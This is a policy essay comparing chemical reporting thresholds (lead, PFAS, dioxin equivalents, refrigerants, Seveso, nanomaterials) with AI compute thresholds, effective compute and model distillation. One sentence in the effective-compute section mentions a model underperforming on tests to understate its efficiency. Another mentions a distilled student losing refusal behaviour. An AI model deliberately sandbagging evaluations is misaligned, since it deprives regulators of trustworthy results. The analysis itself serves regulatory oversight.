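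Commenters' other main objection was that thousands of facilities would have to do paperwork for insignificant releases, and that firms below the threshold would still have to check their quantities every year. The EPA agreed about the yearly check and estimated that it would take 1.6 hours in the first year and 0.4 hours in each later year. It rejected the idea that small releases are insignificant, because lead accumulates and several small sources can affect the same community.

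When a threshold is low, the number of facilities that must report can depend heavily on uncertain data, as with lead in natural gas. A footnote in the analysis of the proposal estimated that a 10-pound threshold would require 35,376 more facilities to report if the available figures for lead in natural gas were right. That is three times as many facilities as the 1999 rule affected. The EPA left them out of its totals because it doubted the figures, and it later found a study that had detected no lead in gas. Even if lead were present at the study's detection limit, a manufacturer at the 90th percentile of gas use would handle about 0.05 pounds of it a year.

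The EPA has since added few chemicals to its PBT class. The agency's *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals Rules Under the TRI Program* lists one more rule, from 2016, for the flame retardant hexabromocyclododecane. The EPA later added a synthetic musk used in fragrances. Both chemicals have reporting thresholds of 100 pounds.

### PFAS and the small-concentration exemption

In December 2019, Congress used a defence spending law to add 172 per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) to the TRI, with a threshold of 100 pounds for each. PFAS are synthetic compounds whose strong carbon-fluorine bonds make them very hard to break down. No agency had to test each compound against the PBT criteria first. More PFAS join the list automatically each January, for instance after the EPA finalises a toxicity value, and by October 2023 the total was 189.

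The lower threshold produced few reports at first. According to the EPA's *Changes to Reporting Requirements for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2023), the agency received 89 reports from 38 facilities in the first year, covering only 43 of the 172 compounds, and 87 reports from 42 facilities the next year.

This was partly because Congress had lowered the threshold without putting PFAS on the EPA's list of chemicals of special concern, so facilities could still use the short form and ignore small concentrations in mixtures (under 1% for most chemicals). A factory that used 200,000 pounds of a coating with 0.5% of one PFAS handled 1,000 pounds of that PFAS, ten times the threshold, but did not have to count any of it.

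The 2023 rule put PFAS on the list of chemicals of special concern, which removed these exemptions starting with reports for 2024. Suppliers must tell customers which listed chemicals their products contain, and the rule also ended the small-concentration exemption from that duty for every chemical on the special concern list. Without that information, a customer may not know that it has anything to count. The EPA expected between 623 and 2,015 additional reports a year, or 7 to 23 times the number in the first year.

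Many commenters objected that the EPA had not shown that PFAS meet the criteria for special concern. PFAS in general are highly persistent, but in the rule the agency claimed only that some of them accumulate in people and wildlife. Regulating the whole family avoids the delay of testing compounds one by one, but it also requires reports on some compounds that might not qualify individually. Other commenters wanted an even lower threshold, but the EPA left it at 100 pounds. The small number of early reports doesn't show whether that is too high, because the exemptions had kept an unknown amount from being reported.

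### The lower compute threshold for biological models

Executive Order 14110 split its compute threshold in a similar way. It set the threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. That reduction happens to fall between the TRI's reductions for its two PBT classes. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that much computation cost about $70,000. A university laboratory could afford that, so the lower threshold covered a different group of developers, much as the mercury threshold brought in factories whose operators had never thought they handled mercury.

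One plausible argument for the lower number is that a model trained only on biological sequences uses all its computation on one subject, so it may become dangerous in that subject at a size where a general chatbot would still be harmless. But the order included no measurement to support this, and no criterion like a half-life for deciding which kinds of training data deserve a lower threshold. Although its definition of a risky model also named chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, the order set a separate threshold only for biology.

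The word "primarily" had much the same effect as the TRI's small-concentration exemption. If a general model were trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, 5% of them on biological sequences, it would have used 4.5 × 10^24 operations on biology, 45 times the lower threshold. The order would not have covered it, because its total was below 10^26 and its data were not primarily biological. The order would have covered a purely biological model trained with 2 × 10^23 operations. Whether the general model would know more biology is an open question, since computation on mixed data may not teach a subject as efficiently. The order counted only total operations, so it did not measure how much biology either model had learned.

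President Trump revoked the order before it had much effect, and the EU, California and New York did not copy the split. So there are no reports like those on PFAS to show whether 10^23 was too high or too low.

### Evidence for listing further domains

To justify a lower threshold for another kind of specialised model, such as one trained mainly on chemical reactions or software vulnerabilities, a regulator would first need to show that such models reach a dangerous ability with less computation than general ones. Suppose general models could plan the synthesis of a nerve agent only when trained with more than 10^26 operations, while several chemistry models could do so at around 10^24. That would support a threshold for chemistry models at least 100 times lower. A single chemistry model would be weak evidence, because its developer might have used better data or methods, so the regulator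 would need results from models of several sizes in each group.

The ability test would have to fit the field, and the lead dispute is most relevant here. A test of how well a model predicts protein function can rank biological models, but it is meaningless for a model of computer code. A general question-answering test would also be unsuitable, since a specialised model may not produce sentences. And if nearly every model in a field passed, as every metal passes the persistence test, the test could not help the regulator choose among them.

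Stricter duties need stronger evidence. The EPA accepted a half-life of two months as enough to require reporting, whereas international bodies had wanted six months to ban a chemical. By the same logic, modest evidence could justify asking small developers to notify the regulator and describe their model. Requiring them to hold a model back from release would need much stronger evidence.

Evidence on small models is hardest to get before regulators lower the reporting threshold. The EPA had the same difficulty and started with chemicals that other programmes, such as the US-Canadian agreement on the Great Lakes, had already identified. An AI regulator could test published models that fall below the general threshold, or require reports for a limited period to find out how many developers there are. It should count them before setting a permanent threshold, because one doubtful figure for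 lead in natural gas could have added 35,000 facilities to the EPA's reporting programme.

It would also need a rule for mixed training data, such as a threshold on the computation used on the listed kind of data, whatever its share of the total. Developers would then have to record how much of each kind they use and ask their suppliers about datasets they buy. If the evidence supported only part of the case, the regulator could adopt the higher of two possible thresholds while it waits for better tests, as the EPA did with lead.

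## Weighting quantities by potency, from toxic equivalents to effective compute

The TRI's 0.1-gram threshold for dioxins counts every compound by plain weight, although some of them are thousands of times more toxic than others. Regulators can avoid this by multiplying each amount by a potency weight, a factor that converts it into the equivalent amount of a reference substance, and then adding up the results:

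Weighted total = (amount 1 × weight 1) + (amount 2 × weight 2) + …

The reference substance has a weight of 1. If another substance has a weight of 0.1, ten grams of it count as one gram of the reference. A plain threshold in effect gives everything a weight of 1. The compute thresholds do this with every floating-point operation, however efficient the training method.

### Toxic equivalents for dioxins

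For dioxins, the reference is TCDD, the most potent of the family. Toxicologists call the weights toxic equivalency factors and the weighted total the toxic equivalent. Twelve PCBs that act like dioxins also have factors. *Occurrence and Distribution of Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs) from Sele River* lists the values the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted for them in 2005, which run from 0.1 for PCB 126 down to 0.00003 for eight others, including PCB 118. One gram of PCB 126 therefore counts as much as 3.3 kilograms of PCB 118, whereas a gram of either counts the same toward the TRI's 10-pound threshold for PCBs.

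Adding the compounds up makes sense because they are thought to cause harm in the same way, by binding to a protein in cells called the aryl hydrocarbon receptor. According to *Relative Effect Potency Estimates of Dioxin-like Activity*, the factors can be used only if the toxic effect comes through this receptor and the effects of the compounds in a mixture add up. The method does not cover harm caused in other ways. A 2026 study, *Mixture Effects of Metals, PCBs, Dioxins, and Furans on Liver Function*, calculated a toxic equivalent for the dioxin-like compounds in people's blood but had to analyse heavy metals and PCBs that are not dioxin-like separately, because they have no factors and so add nothing to the total.

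WHO expert panels set the factors. According to *Evaluation of relative effect potencies (REPs) for dioxin-like compounds*, they published the first set after a 1993 evaluation and later gave mammals, birds and fish separate factors. So the weight depends on the animal as well as the compound. In 2005, the panel chose its factors from a scale on which each value is roughly three times the last (0.03, 0.1, 0.3), so rounding alone could make a factor up to 1.8 times too high or too low.

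A new panel met in October 2022 with almost twice as many datasets, fitted a statistical model to them and stopped rounding to those steps. It halved the factor for PCB 126 to 0.05. For the eight weakest PCBs, it kept the old value because the data were too thin to improve on it. Under the new factors, ten grams of PCB 126 count as half a gram of TCDD instead of one gram, so a site just above a limit expressed in toxic equivalents could drop below it without any cleanup. This happens only once the people who apply the limit adopt the new factors, which takes time. The EU's food safety authority used the 2005 set in its 2018 opinion, *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins*, and the liver study was still using it in 2026.

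### Carbon dioxide equivalents and leak checks

Climate law uses the same arithmetic with carbon dioxide as the reference. It weights each gas by its global warming potential, which is the warming that one kilogram causes over 100 years divided by the warming from one kilogram of carbon dioxide. Multiplying the tonnes of a gas by this factor gives tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

The EU's refrigerant rules switched from plain to weighted amounts. Until the mid-2010s, operators had to have a cooling system checked for leaks if it held 3 kilograms or more of any fluorinated gas. *Regulation (EU) No 517/2014* replaced this with a threshold of 5 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, and *Regulation (EU) 2024/573*, now in force, kept that threshold.

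R-404A, long a common refrigerant in supermarkets, is a mixture of three gases. The regulation weights a mixture by adding up each component's share multiplied by its weight:

(44% × 3,500) + (4% × 1,430) + (52% × 4,470) = 3,922

About 1.3 kilograms of R-404A reach the threshold of 5 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. R-32, a gas common in newer air conditioners, counts as 675 times its mass in CO2, so it takes about 7.4 kilograms to reach the threshold. The old rule set the threshold at 3 kilograms for both gases, which is 11.8 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for R-404A and 2.0 tonnes for R-32. The weighted threshold brought in systems with about 1.3 to 3 kilograms of R-404A, the more potent gas, and released systems with 3 to about 7.4 kilograms of R-32.

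It also gives firms a reason to choose gases with low weights. The European Union reports in the preamble to the 2024 regulation that the supply of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the main group of these gases, fell by 37% in tonnes and by 47% in CO2 equivalent between 2015 and 2019. The average tonne therefore had about 16% less warming potential. Leak checks probably caused only a small part of this drop, since the EU also limits total HFC sales with quotas, also counted in CO2 equivalent, and bans the highest-weight gases from some equipment.

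The regulation still uses plain kilograms where the weights give an unwanted result. Some newer refrigerants break down so quickly that their weights are near or below 1. HFC-1234yf has a weight of 0.501, so a system would have to hold about 10 tonnes of it to reach the general threshold of 5 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, and no ordinary system would need a leak check. The threshold for this group is therefore 1 kilogram. For electrical switchgear, a limit in kilograms makes the rule looser, because equipment with less than 6 kilograms of gas is exempt from leak checks. The usual gas, sulphur hexafluoride, has a weight of 24,300, so 6 kilograms of it amount to 146 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 29 times the general threshold.

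### Revised weights and firms near the threshold

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes the weights and revises them with each major report. The weight for R-32 was 650 in 1995, 550 in 2001, 675 in 2007, 677 in 2013 and 771 in 2021. The IPCC gives the latest value an uncertainty of about ±38%.

A new IPCC report doesn't change the law automatically, but the European Commission may adopt new values by delegated act. The 2024 regulation uses 2007 weights for HFCs and 2021 weights for most of the other gases. The Montreal Protocol, which limits HFCs worldwide, uses the same 2007 weights, so if the EU alone updated them, its quotas and the treaty's limits would be on different scales.

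The next table shows how much of each refrigerant reaches 5 tonnes under three sets of weights. Only the first set applies in law. The regulation also lists weights for warming over 20 years, but only for information.

| Weights | R-404A | Amount that reaches 5 tonnes | R-32 | Amount that reaches 5 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 report, 100 years (in force) | 3,922 | 1.3 kg | 675 | 7.4 kg |
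| 2021 report, 100 years | 4,728 | 1.1 kg | 771 | 6.5 kg |
| 2021 report, 20 years | 7,208 | 0.7 kg | 2,690 | 1.9 kg |

A shop freezer holding 1.2 kilograms of R-404A counts as 4.7 tonnes of CO2 equivalent today and needs no leak check. With the 2021 weights, it would count as 5.7 tonnes and need one. A revision of this size affects only systems fairly close to the threshold, but choosing a different time horizon matters far more. Per kilogram, R-404A causes 5.8 times as much warming as R-32 over 100 years but only 2.7 times as much over 20 years, because R-32 does most of its warming early. Scientists can measure how long each gas lasts, but whether to count 20 or 100 years of warming is a policy decision.

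### The Seveso sum

The EU's Seveso directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), aims to prevent major industrial accidents. It is named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud containing TCDD in 1976. The directive covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, and it adds up different substances even though they have no shared reference. It sets two thresholds for most of these substances. A lower-tier site must have an accident-prevention policy, and an upper-tier site also needs a safety report and emergency plans.

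If no single substance reaches its own threshold, the operator divides the quantity of each one by its threshold and adds up the fractions:

(quantity 1 ÷ threshold 1) + (quantity 2 ÷ threshold 2) + …

The directive covers the site if the sum is 1 or more. Each substance's quantity in the sum is weighted by 1 divided by its threshold.

A site might hold 12 tonnes of bromine, which has a lower-tier threshold of 20 tonnes and an upper-tier threshold of 100, and half a tonne of arsenic pentoxide, which has thresholds of 1 and 2 tonnes. For the lower tier, the sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the directive covers the site even though neither substance reaches its threshold alone. For the upper tier, the sum is 0.12 + 0.25 = 0.37, so the stricter duties don't apply. Operators count the largest quantity likely to be present at any one time. They may ignore a substance at 2% or less of its threshold if,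 where it is kept, it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

The operator works out separate sums for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and hazards to the environment. Suppose the same site also holds 2,000 tonnes of a potassium nitrate fertiliser whose lower threshold is 5,000 tonnes. Because the fertiliser feeds fires, its fraction of 0.4 goes into the sum for physical hazards and does not add to the toxicity of the bromine. The directive thus assumes that hazards add up within a broad kind of harm, which is a much looser condition than a shared receptor and makes the result less meaningful. A toxic equivalent estimates a dose, whereas a Seveso sum of 1.1 only means that the site holds a little more than one threshold's worth of danger, and the thresholds depend on a good deal of judgement.

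The directive lists dioxins separately, with a threshold of 1 kilogram of TCDD equivalent, and its annex includes the WHO's 2005 factors for calculating that equivalent. The WHO's 2022 revision of the factors will not affect the entry until the EU amends it.

A sum of this kind could have closed the gap that the word "primarily" left in Executive Order 14110. The order's thresholds were 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological data. For a general model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, 5% of them on biological data, the general part of the sum is 0.86 and the biological part is 45, so the total is far above 1. But the sum would also cover a model trained with only 5 × 10^24 operations if 2% of them were used on biological data. That would be reasonable only if an operation used on biological data counted for as much in a general model as in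 a specialised one.

### Effective compute

Effective compute applies a potency weight to computation. It is the number of operations used in training, multiplied by a factor for how much more efficient the training method is than a reference method:

Effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

Researchers find the factor by training models of several sizes with the reference method and plotting their performance against the compute used. They then train a model with the new method and use the curve to find how much compute the reference method would have needed to match its performance. If the new model took 2 × 10^25 operations and the reference method would have needed 8 × 10^25, the factor is 4 and the new model's effective compute is 8 × 10^25.

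Heim and Koessler cite Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI called for tests at every doubling of effective compute in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. Both companies have since rewritten those documents.

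Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for full tests of a model that had at least four times the effective compute of the last one fully tested. A developer can reach that factor with four times the operations, or with twice the operations and a method twice as efficient. The policy also called for full tests after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and in other ways of drawing better performance from a model, which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it had no metric for them. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a mix of datasets, such as coding and science, relevant to the dangers it was watching for, but it described how to do so as an open research question and reserved the right to change the metric.

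The rule also depended on how often Anthropic checked whether full tests were due. The LessWrong post *anthropic rewrote its rsp* objected that in the 2024 version Anthropic promised only to do this "routinely", and called for a fixed commitment to run the full tests at least every six months. An Anthropic employee disputed this in the comments.

Anthropic dropped the trigger in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omitted the preliminary assessment to which the factor of four belonged. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A footnote still uses effective compute to measure the pace of progress. If a normal year brings three times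 the compute and three times the efficiency, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and a year at double that pace would bring an 81-fold scaleup. Anthropic had full access to its own training methods and results, and it tried the measure as a trigger for more than two years before replacing it with a schedule and its own judgement.

### How fast training methods improve

Writing effective compute into law requires an estimate of the efficiency factor. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) studied image-recognition models and found that better methods doubled effective compute about every 9 months (95% interval 3.6 to 25.4), which is a factor of 2.5 a year (1.4 to 10). For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a formula relating performance to compute and date, and found a doubling time of 8.4 months (interval 4.5 to 14.3). This is the source of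 the common figure of "about 3x a year", though the interval corresponds to anything from 1.8x to 6.3x.

Other estimates are higher. One is about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. Another, 16x to 60x a year, is for the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities. A developer who is catching up can also use better data and learn from the outputs of stronger models, so this figure should be higher than one for training methods alone. The 3x estimate covers only pre-training and leaves out improvements in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it is probably too low as a guide to what a given number of operations can achieve.

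Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 10^26 operations of effective compute, using today's methods as the reference. Two years later, a developer will reach it with fewer raw operations. The cost column scales down Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations at 2024 prices.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over two years | Raw FLOP that match 10^26 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
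| 1x (bottom of the 1 to 50x range) | 1x | 10^26 | $70 million |
| 3x | 9x | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7.8 million |
| 6x | 36x | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| 16x | 256x | 3.9 × 10^23 | $270,000 |
| 50x (top of the 1 to 50x range) | 2,500x | 4.0 × 10^22 | $28,000 |
| 60x | 3,600x | 2.8 × 10^22 | $19,000 |

At 3x a year, the American threshold would be close to the European one after two years. At 60x, it would be below the order's old threshold for biological models, and a small firm could afford to cross it out of its office budget. Within the interval around the 3x estimate, the equivalent threshold after two years could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^25, a 13-fold range. By comparison, the uncertainty in the weight for R-32 is 38%, and the latest revision changed that weight by 14%.

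More data might narrow these estimates, but a single factor may not exist at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that measured efficiency gains depend strongly on the amount of compute and on the reference point. Developers of notable models have increased their compute about fourfold each year. If a new method saves little in a small run and a lot in a large one, its measured benefit will grow each year because the runs are growing, and a plot of efficiency against time will appear to show a steady stream of better methods. On this account, much of the measured progress may come from scale.

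An efficiency factor that depends on the size of the training run would have a serious defect as a potency weight, because a regulator would need a separate factor for each method at each scale. A kilogram of R-32, by contrast, has the same weight of 675 in a window unit and a warehouse chiller. Applying the factor from a run of 10^26 operations to a university's run of 10^23 would overstate the university's effective compute, perhaps by a lot.

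### What chemical weights have that compute lacks

| | Reference | Who sets the weights | Size of the error | When the weight is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic equivalents | TCDD | WHO panels | Up to 1.8x from the 2005 rounding alone | Before the firm acts |
| CO2 equivalents | Carbon dioxide | IPCC, then the Commission | About 38% either way for R-32 | Before the firm acts |
| Seveso sum | Each substance's own threshold | EU lawmakers | As good as the thresholds | Before the firm acts |
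| Effective compute | A model and a test that the user picks | Each developer | 13x after two years, within one estimate | After training |

Compute has no agreed reference. Heim and Koessler point out that any efficiency factor depends on how one measures performance, and researchers haven't agreed on a measure. Test loss, the model's error on text it has not seen, improves smoothly with compute but is a poor guide to what the model can do in the world. Ability tests are closer to the risk, but they are harder to run, and scores can jump suddenly. Researchers would also have to agree on whether to measure before or after fine-tuning and which prompting techniques to allow. A method could correctly be rated four times as efficient on test loss and ten times as efficient on a coding benchmark.

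For effective compute, the closest thing to a common mechanism is that more compute lowers a model's loss, and lower loss tends to improve its abilities. This link is much less dependable than the shared receptor behind toxic equivalents. It is also unclear whether efficiency gains from different sources add or multiply, since some methods may work well only in combination.

No organization publishes the factors for effective compute, either. A technician can look up the factor for R-404A before buying a freezer, and an inspector can weigh the gas and check the calculation. A developer learns the efficiency factor only by training the model, so a law based on it could not reliably require notice before training. To check the factor, a regulator would need access to methods that companies keep secret, and publishing it could show rivals how far ahead a developer is. A developer could also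 understate its factor by letting the model do badly on the tests. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation, although they considered the concept promising. They thought a standard basket of tests could one day make it the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

A regulator could avoid most of these difficulties by using one factor for everyone, based only on the date. If methods improve threefold each year, multiplying every developer's compute by 3 after the first year has the same effect as dividing the threshold by 3. Developers would not have to disclose their methods, and they could work out in advance whether a run would cross the threshold. The AI Act already allows something close to this, because it lets the Commission amend its threshold to account for algorithmic improvements.

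A uniform factor overcounts the compute of developers using old methods and undercounts that of developers using the best ones, who are the most likely to build something dangerous. It would also bring in more small developers each year. Heim and Koessler add that the rate of efficiency gains is only an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall, since society may get better at coping with models of a given ability. The Commission would still need to choose a rate, and after two years, annual rates of 3x and 6x give thresholds that differ by a factor of four.

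## Nanomaterials and the failure of mass thresholds for potent small quantities

The potency weights for dioxins and refrigerants give each substance one number, which applies to every gram of it. That scheme doesn't fit nanomaterials, which consist of particles about 1 to 100 nanometres across (a human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide). A mass threshold counts a gram of such particles the same as a gram of the same substance in coarser form, though the two can behave quite differently. Gold, for example, can look red or purple at this scale.

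### Surface area per gram

Chemical reactions take place at a particle's surface, so a material with more surface per gram is generally more reactive. The EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), a reporting rule, gives this as a reason to consider surface area when assessing toxicity. For solid spheres the calculation is short:

Surface area per gram (m²) = 6,000 ÷ (density in g/cm³ × diameter in nanometres)

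Titanium dioxide, the common white pigment, has a density of about 4.2 grams per cubic centimetre. The table compares 200-nanometre particles, roughly the size in ordinary white paint, with 20-nanometre particles.

| Titanium dioxide | 200 nm | 20 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Surface area per gram | 7.1 m² | 71 m² |
| Particles per gram | 57 trillion | 57,000 trillion |
| Surface area of one tonne | 7.1 km² | 71 km² |
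| Mass with a surface area of 7.1 km² | 1 tonne | 100 kg |

For a given mass, reducing particle diameter tenfold gives ten times the surface area and a thousand times as many particles. Real powders have less surface area than this because small particles fuse together.

The finer powder is not necessarily ten times as toxic. Shape, coating and solubility also matter, and some nanoparticles can enter cells that coarser ones can't. The EPA said its rule was not based on an assumption that nanoscale materials as a class are harmful. The calculation shows only that tonnage is a poor guide to how much reactive material a firm handles.

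### How a nanoform could escape REACH

*Nanomaterials and REACH*, by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), explains that REACH treats a nanoform as one form of a substance and that firms register it together with the ordinary bulk form. A firm adds up its tonnes of both. This left two gaps.

A firm that makes 900 kilograms of the 20-nanometre powder a year and none of the pigment doesn't have to register, although its output has as much surface area as nine tonnes of the pigment. If it also makes 2,000 tonnes of the pigment, it has to register in the top tonnage band. But until 2020 no provision of REACH mentioned nanomaterials, so its registration file could rest entirely on tests of the pigment. Firms registered only four substances as nanomaterials in the registration round that ended in May 2013.

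Treating every nanoform as a separate substance would have closed the second gap but widened the first. A firm with 600 kilograms of a pigment and 600 kilograms of its nanoform has to register today because the total exceeds a tonne. If the two were counted separately, neither would reach the threshold.

### New data under the old one-tonne threshold

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018) revised REACH's annexes with effect from 1 January 2020. Registrants must now describe each nanoform's particle sizes, shape, surface treatment and surface area. They can group similar nanoforms into a set if they show that the differences within the set don't affect the risk. If they use data from one form to show that another is safe, they must justify doing so scientifically.

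The basic acute toxicity test for nanoforms is also now by inhalation instead of by mouth, unless people are unlikely to breathe the material in. Firms can no longer skip the test on water fleas just because a nanoform doesn't dissolve. Between 1 and 10 tonnes, firms must supply toxicity data on an existing substance only if it meets certain risk criteria, and an insoluble nanoform with widespread uses now meets them. The Commission used insolubility as a stand-in because the software that predicts toxicity from chemical structure did not yet work for nanoforms.

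The 2018 reform of REACH kept the one-tonne registration threshold, although the European Parliament had called in 2009 for simplified registration below one tonne. Sweden's chemicals agency later proposed a threshold of 10 kilograms for nanomaterials, and German federal authorities proposed 100 kilograms. The Commission can amend the annexes through a fairly quick committee procedure, but changing the threshold would have reopened the whole regulation. The reform therefore covered nanoforms included in bulk registrations, but not a firm with only 900 kilograms of a substance.

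Early compliance was poor. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) reported in February 2020 that it had received 95 submissions covering 36 substances, when it had expected about 300. Half of the submissions failed the completeness check. By 31 May, submissions covered 54 substances and 74% were complete, according to the Nanotechnology Industries Association, a trade body. The main weakness was the justification for grouping nanoforms into sets.

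Five years on, German authorities still found that many files lacked the required data on what the nanoforms are and how they behave, according to the Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025). Two pigment makers' associations, Eurocolour and VdMi (2025), replied that the files are complete. They argue that many pigments became nanomaterials only through a new definition, so decades-old tests already used the same particles. That is plausible for an old pigment whose maker can show that the specification never changed, but the file must still describe the particles.

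ECHA has found such a failure in at least one major product, synthetic amorphous silica. In a *Decision on a compliance check of a set of nanoforms*, it ordered a registrant to define and justify the boundaries of its set by April 2024.

### France's 100 grams and the American one-time report

Since 2013, France has required anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanoscale substance in a year to declare it. That threshold is a ten-thousandth of the one in REACH. By the formula above, 100 grams of the 20-nanometre powder has about 7,100 square metres of surface, the area of a football pitch.

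The first round brought 3,409 declarations from 933 declarants, according to the Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation. The French health and safety agency could say only that they covered between 243 and 422 substances. By 2017 the agency had received 52,000 reports, and production and imports totalled over 400,000 tonnes a year. The register gave the government information about a trade that REACH files had barely recorded, including the many companies and research bodies involved.

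The low threshold was good at finding firms but much less useful for getting the scientific data needed to judge risk. In *Nanomaterials* (2020), ANSES found that 90% of the data on characteristics such as size, surface area and surface charge were unusable, and that only 10% of reports gave correct information on use. It blamed the leeway companies had received when the scheme began, and suggested a system for checking the entries. A distributor can read a weight off an invoice, but needs the maker's help or a laboratory to report a surface charge.

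The 2017 US rule has no minimum tonnage. Anyone who makes or processes a nanoscale form of a chemical for its special properties must report once to the EPA, giving the volume, the uses, and any health and safety information the firm knows or can reasonably find out. The rule doesn't require new tests. Reports on new forms are due at least 135 days before production starts, or within 30 days of the decision to produce if the firm decides later than that.

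The rule instead exempts companies with sales below $11 million a year, however much of the material they make, and companies that handle small quantities solely for research. The EPA said in advance that it would publish only the non-confidential parts of the reports, not an inventory based on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what information the rule produced.

### Counting surface or particles instead of grams

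These laws do use surface area and particle number, but not to decide who must register. The EU defines a nanoform by particle count, requiring at least half of the particles to have a dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres. The United States exempts a material if less than 1% of it by weight is in that range.

The EU test, based on the number of particles, and the US test, based on weight, can give opposite results. In a powder with equal numbers of 20-nanometre and 200-nanometre particles, each small particle weighs a thousandth as much as a large one, so the small ones make up about 0.1% of the weight. The powder is a nanoform in the EU but exempt in the United States. To reach the US threshold of 1% of the weight, the small particles would have to be about 91% of the total number.

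Surface area comes closest to being a trigger in the US test for whether a firm has made a new form of a material and must file another report. In the EPA's example, a material has a surface area of 50 square metres per gram, with a standard deviation of 5. A new version at 85 is seven standard deviations away, and counts as a new form if the firm also changed its process to alter the particles and their average size shifted by a similar number of standard deviations. A new shape or coating can also make a new form.

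The EU's 2011 definition of nanomaterials included an optional criterion for legislation based on surface area per unit volume, which BfR's *Nanomaterialien und REACH* gives as 60 square metres per cubic centimetre. Solid spheres 100 nanometres wide have exactly this ratio. The REACH annexes did not include the criterion.

No official text seems to explain why the registration threshold leaves out surface area, but the practical obstacles are clear. The BfR paper notes a lack of standard measuring methods, and the German review reported in 2025 that methods suited to nanomaterials were still missing. The EPA warns that small changes in how a laboratory runs a test can greatly alter the result. A firm near a surface-area threshold could dispute every measurement, whereas customs officers already record weight.

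It is also unclear whether surface area is always the right measure. The 2018 annexes call for registrants to use an appropriate metric for the safety assessment, and preferably several, including mass.

A lower mass threshold for nanoforms would avoid most of this. Under the German proposal of 100 kilograms, a threshold quantity of 20-nanometre titanium dioxide powder has the same total surface area as a tonne of 200-nanometre pigment. The Swedish figure of 10 kilograms gives the same surface area for 2-nanometre particles. Neither figure would suit every particle size, but a firm that knew it had a nanoform could check whether it reached the threshold by weighing the material.

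### Small AI models that learn from larger ones

Compute has a similar problem when a small model learns from a larger one. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes:

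6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 14 times below the European threshold and about 140 times below the American one. Suppose the developer then trains it on a billion tokens written by a far stronger model. This adds 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.007%, to the total, excluding any of the stronger model's own training that a law might also count. The weaker model could still become much better at, say, writing code.

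The comparison with particles is only partial. A particle's surface area can be calculated from its geometry, but nobody can calculate how much a student model will learn from its teacher, so a regulator would have to test the student. A small student also usually remains weaker overall.

REACH's second gap also has a counterpart here. A developer might test the teacher thoroughly and release the student based on those results, even though the student may keep a dangerous skill and lose some of the teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The rule in the 2018 annexes would suit this case well. A developer could rely on the teacher's results only with a scientific reason why they hold for the student. The experience with sets of nanoforms suggests that developers would do worst at providing this justification.

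### Designation under the AI Act

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk only if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and the provider can later ask it to reconsider.

Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission weighs. Some concern the model's size, including its parameters, training data and compute. Others concern its capabilities, such as its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and the kinds of input and output it handles, such as biological sequences. The rest concern reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, and the number of registered end users also counts. Reach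 measures exposure, which training compute does not, and it matters particularly for small models because they are cheap to run and can spread widely.

The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but no designation of a model below the threshold appears to have become public by December 2026. This is little evidence of whether the power to designate such models works, because the Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. It may be that no small model qualified, or that nobody had looked closely enough.

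Lowering the compute threshold to 10^23 FLOP would automatically cover small models such as the 8-billion-parameter model above. But it would cover that model both before and after distillation, so it would not help the regulator find the dangerous version. It would also cover many small developers, most of them presumably harmless.

Designation can identify the right model because it is based on capability, but only if the Commission knows the model exists, and developers below the threshold have no duty to notify it. Case-by-case review is also slow, as it was for existing chemicals before REACH, and AI developers release new models far faster than chemical firms introduced new substances.

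The two remedies would probably work better together. A low compute threshold could require a short notice, and the Commission could use the notices to decide which models to test and perhaps designate. The French register suggests limiting the notice to facts a small developer already has, such as the compute used, the expected number of users and the name of any teacher model. If the notice also required test results, many would be unusable, as many of the register's surface charge entries were.

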